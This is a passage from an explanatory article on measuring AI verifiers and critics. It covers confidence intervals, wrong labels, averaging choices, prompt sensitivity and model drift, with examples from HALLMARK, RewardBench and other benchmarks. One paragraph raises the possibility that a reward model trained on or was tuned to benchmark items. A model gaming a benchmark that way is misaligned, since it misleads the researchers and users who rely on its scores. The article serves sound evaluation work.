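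A paired comparison looks only at the solutions on which exactly one verifier is right. If d is their share of all items and g is the gap in accuracy, then:

standard error of the gap = √((d − g²) / n)

| | Only A right | Only B right | Gap and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same mistakes | 9 | 1 | 8 ± 6 points |
| Often different mistakes | 18 | 10 | 8 ± 10 points |

The headline scores are the same in both rows, but only the first row is good evidence that A is better. Readers can't tell which row applies from two published averages, so researchers need to release the verdict on each item.

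There is no simple formula for the uncertainty in the gap between two F1 scores, so researchers often estimate it with a paired bootstrap. They draw a new test set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and score both verifiers on it. They do this thousands of times to see how much the gap varies. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) used this method in *HALLMARK* to compare verifiers that check whether bibliography entries describe real publications. On one part of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.3 F1 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The interval for the gap ran from −1.5 to +2.2 points, which includes zero, so this result is no reason to prefer either model.

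### Wrong labels

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect verifier has a measured accuracy of only 95%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. Measures that give a rare class equal weight can fall much further. If 900 of 1,000 solutions are correct and 5% of the labels in each class are flipped, the answer key marks 140 solutions as incorrect, although 45 of these are correct. A perfect verifier rejects only 95 of the 140, so its measured TNR is 68%, its balanced accuracy 84% and its balanced F1 81%.

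Random label errors shrink the expected accuracy gap between two verifiers but don't reverse it, though the gap can reverse if one verifier shares many of the errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Verifier A agrees with 940 of the correct labels and 2 of the wrong ones, so it scores 94.2% but is actually right 98.8% of the time. Verifier B agrees with 930 of the correct labels and 30 of the wrong ones, so it scores 96.0% but is right only 95.0% of the time.

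For example, a check of HALLMARK against live databases found that 27 entries labelled as hallucinated (invented or garbled by a language model) were real papers. Sonnet had flagged 19 of them and Opus 8. The published rates imply that under the original labels, Sonnet would have wrongly flagged about 62 valid entries and Opus about 71. Under the corrected labels, both wrongly flag about 80, and Sonnet's error rate is slightly higher.

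In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked the labels of 1,749 items from 14 datasets that test whether a document supports a statement. Four language models judged every item, and other models checked their explanations whenever a verdict differed from the label. The researchers then read the 344 items that this process flagged as suspicious. They corrected 117 items (6.7% of all items) that they judged mislabelled and removed 159 (9.1%) that they judged ambiguous.

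| Verifier | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after | Rank among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1st, then 1st |
| MiniCheck (7B), trained for fact-checking | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2nd, then 5th |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3rd, then 2nd |

MiniCheck's fall may be overstated. People reviewed only items where a language model had disagreed with the label, so every correction moved a label towards a language model's verdict. That could favour the eight general models over MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the comparison, but other language models may make similar mistakes.

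The main evidence on reward-model benchmarks comes from *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026), which uses answers from 114 models to about 21,000 items. Item response theory, originally a way to analyse exams, relates each answer to the ability of whoever gave it. If an item is labelled correctly, stronger models choose the labelled answer more often. The method flags an item if the assumption that the strongest models never choose the labelled answer fits the answers better than the assumption that they always do.

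It flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could analyse. The rate ranged from under 1% in RewardBench's Reasoning section to 21% for precise instruction following in RewardBench 2 and 32% for RM-Bench's hard chat pairs. GPT-5.4 classed 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as mislabelled, based on the judgements of several strong models.

The 32% figure has more than one possible interpretation. In these pairs the wrong response has the richer style, and Land and Bikel suggest that the plainer one is sometimes worse overall, despite the error planted in the other. But strong models, including GPT-5.4, may prefer the richer style. Land and Bikel acknowledge that they can't tell from answer patterns alone whether a label is wrong or strong models tend to choose the wrong answer.

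The same uncertainty affects their most striking result. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, a leader on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have trained on benchmark items, or its developers may have tuned it to these benchmarks. However, about 70% of the flagged preference items come from RM-Bench, and if some of those labels are right, part of Skywork's unusual agreement comes from judging the items correctly.

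Human checks have covered fewer items, but their results are more reassuring. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three doctoral students labelled each of 50 RewardBench items that the ten best models most often got wrong. Their majority label matched the benchmark's 98% of the time. Wrong labels should be especially common among such items, so this level of agreement is hard to reconcile with the 10–13% of chat items that Land and Bikel flagged in RewardBench. Human labels for those flagged items would help explain the discrepancy.

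Language models were unreliable at labelling HALLMARK entries. When Kim and colleagues tested three of them, the models' majority vote was right on 97.5% of 80 real-world hallucinations but on only 32.7% of 52 real papers that the benchmark had once mislabelled, so the models would have repeated most of the original errors.

### Averages that reverse a ranking

Suppose two verifiers take a test with 400 easy items and 1,000 hard ones.

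| | Easy (400 items) | Hard (1,000 items) | Average over subsets | Average over items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier C | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| Verifier D | 80% | 68% | 74.0% | 71.4% |

C scores higher if the two subsets count equally, and D scores higher if every item counts equally. Neither average is more correct in general. The best weights match the work the verifier will do. Readers can apply those weights only if the researchers publish the subset scores.

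Averaging F1 scores across subsets can give a different result from computing F1 on the pooled items. Suppose a verifier's two accuracies are 90% and 50% in one subset and 50% and 90% in another of the same size and class mix. Its F1 is 64.3% in each subset, so the average is also 64.3%. Pooling the items first gives 70% for both accuracies and an F1 of 70%.

### Different errors behind similar rates

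HALLMARK has 2,526 bibliography entries, 1,490 of which contain one of 14 kinds of error. The table compares GPT-5.1, working from memory, with bibtex-updater, a program that looks up entries in databases. The HALLMARK team built this program alongside the benchmark, so its scores are probably higher than they would be on an independent test.

| Entry | GPT-5.1 | bibtex-updater |
|---|---|---|
| Invented journal or conference | 100% caught | 43.6% caught |
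| Real paper, wrong venue | 85.1% | 44.7% |
| Real paper, wrong authors | 44.8% | 98.5% |
| Title wrong by a word or two | 57.7% | 88.5% |
| Entirely invented paper | 93.4% | 100% |
| All 14 kinds of error (TNR) | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| Valid entries accepted (TPR) | 58.9% | 94.9% |

The two verifiers catch almost the same share of errors overall, but their strengths are nearly opposite. Each kind of error has only 26 to 76 examples in this part of the benchmark. Kim and colleagues estimate that the test can't reliably detect differences smaller than roughly 22 to 39 points, depending on the kind of error. The four large gaps in the table are probably real, but many smaller ones would not be.

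The overall rates also depend on the mix of error types, which the benchmark's makers chose. Kim and colleagues sorted 72 hallucinated citations from real incidents and found that 40 were entirely invented and only three had the wrong authors. Weighting the rates for each error type by this mix would give GPT-5.1 a TNR of about 89% and bibtex-updater about 96%, which reverses their order.

Detection rates also varied with how the errors were made. GPT-5.1 caught 84.6% of the errors that the team made by altering real entries, but only 65.6% of the hallucinations it had written itself. The altered entries make up two-thirds of the errors in this part of the benchmark, so they largely determine the headline rate.

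A ranking can even depend on what counts as an error. Four of the 14 kinds of error describe a real paper inaccurately, such as by giving the wrong venue. When Kim and colleagues rescored 20 systems, counting flags on these entries as false positives, 16 changed rank. The original leader was a two-stage system that sends the entries bibtex-updater can't settle to a language model. Its Matthews correlation dropped from 0.941 to 0.668, putting it behind bibtex-updater alone. Conferences also disagree on the definition. ICML's 2026 instructions don't count a wrong venue as a hallucination, while ICLR's description includes references with "egregiously incorrect" details.

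F1 also depends on the base rate. More than half the entries in this part of HALLMARK are hallucinated, and Sonnet has the highest F1 of the independent verifiers, at 89.3%. If only 2% of entries were hallucinated, about one in ten of Sonnet's flags would be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an F1 of only 62.7%, but about one in six of its flags would be right at that rate because it rarely flags valid entries.

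### Prompts, failed answers and changing models

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested critics on the two hardest subsets of ProcessBench and found that changing a few words of the instructions moved F1 by up to 3–4 points. That is more than the 2.7-point gap between the second- and fourth-ranked verifiers in the 2026 ProcessBench results.

Many answers also had no readable verdict. Some critics tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, repeated themselves endlessly or ran out of tokens. Training on 1,000 examples of well-formed judgements raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's F1 by over 70 points and greatly reduced the number of unreadable verdicts. Much of the gain may therefore have come from finishing the task properly.

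Changing the prompt can alter a verifier's behaviour while barely changing its headline score. Kim and colleagues tried four prompts on 150 HALLMARK entries. With a shorter prompt, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 21.2% of valid entries instead of 58.0%, but it caught 72.0% of the hallucinations instead of 91.4%. Its F1 score only fell from 75.9% to 75.5%, while its balanced accuracy rose from about 67% to 75%.

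The ranking of the four models in this test stayed almost the same under every prompt. Kim and colleagues conclude that rankings are more stable than absolute rates, but most of these models' F1 scores were far apart, so the test provides little evidence about how stable rankings are among models with similar scores.

The rule for scoring missing answers can affect a score as much as the prompt does. On another part of HALLMARK, DeepSeek-R1 returned no verdict on 180 of 831 entries because of technical errors. Its TNR is 80.9% if those entries are left out and 64.4% if they count as accepted.

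Companies can also change a model without changing its name. Between May and September 2026, the share of valid HALLMARK entries that Opus wrongly flagged rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, with the same prompt and settings. Opus had a higher F1 score than Sonnet in May and a slightly lower one in September. A confidence interval from a single run doesn't cover such changes.

### Solutions written by people

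Most of the benchmarks discussed so far use solutions written by models, and a verifier's score on Hard2Verify even depended on which model wrote the solutions. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether results carry over to solutions written by people. They collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems and had models write 224 more in the style of students. Experts marked both sets, as did four critics, who were given a reference solution and a marking scheme.

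The table gives the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the critic's mark and the expert's. Lower is better.

| Critic | Model-written | Student-written | Student answers misjudged by two marks or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.24 | 2.96 | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1.42 | 2.67 | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 5.28 | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.12 | 7.57 | 48.7% |

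All four critics did worse on student-written answers than on model-written ones. Gemini was best on the model-written answers and Qwen on the student-written ones, though the difference between them is small. Vague marking rules don't explain the errors, because when a second person marked 50 of the student answers, the mean squared error was only 0.18 and no mark differed by two or more.

Mao and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater variety of human mistakes, and report that changing the surface style of the answers didn't close it. The handwriting recognition and correction applied to the student answers may also contribute. The comparison also depends on the mix of marks in each set, because answers that deserve full marks or none are easier to mark than those that deserve partial credit. The results cover only 14 problems and could differ on another exam. Even so, a teacher who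 wants to use a critic for marking should test it on students' work first.

### What to report beside a headline score

- **The number of items in each class, with a 95% interval.** With 100 incorrect solutions, a TNR of 80% is uncertain by about 8 points. The interval should allow for items that share a problem or solution.
- **Verdicts on individual items.** An 8-point gap between two verifiers can be convincing or inconclusive, depending on how often only one of them is right.
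- **TPR and TNR separately.** GPT-5.1's F1 stayed the same while the share of valid entries it wrongly flagged fell by 37 points.
- **Scores and item counts for each subset, kind of error and source.** Reweighting the kinds of error reversed the order of GPT-5.1 and bibtex-updater.
- **The definition of an error and a human check of the labels.** The check should include a random sample as well as the items that models dispute, because the models may share the labels' mistakes.
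- **The prompt, threshold, token limit, model version, test date and treatment of missing answers.** Small changes in wording moved ProcessBench scores by 3–4 points, and Opus changed between May and September under the same name.
- **Who wrote the solutions.** Gemini's mean squared error was more than twice as high on students' answers as on models' answers to the same problems.
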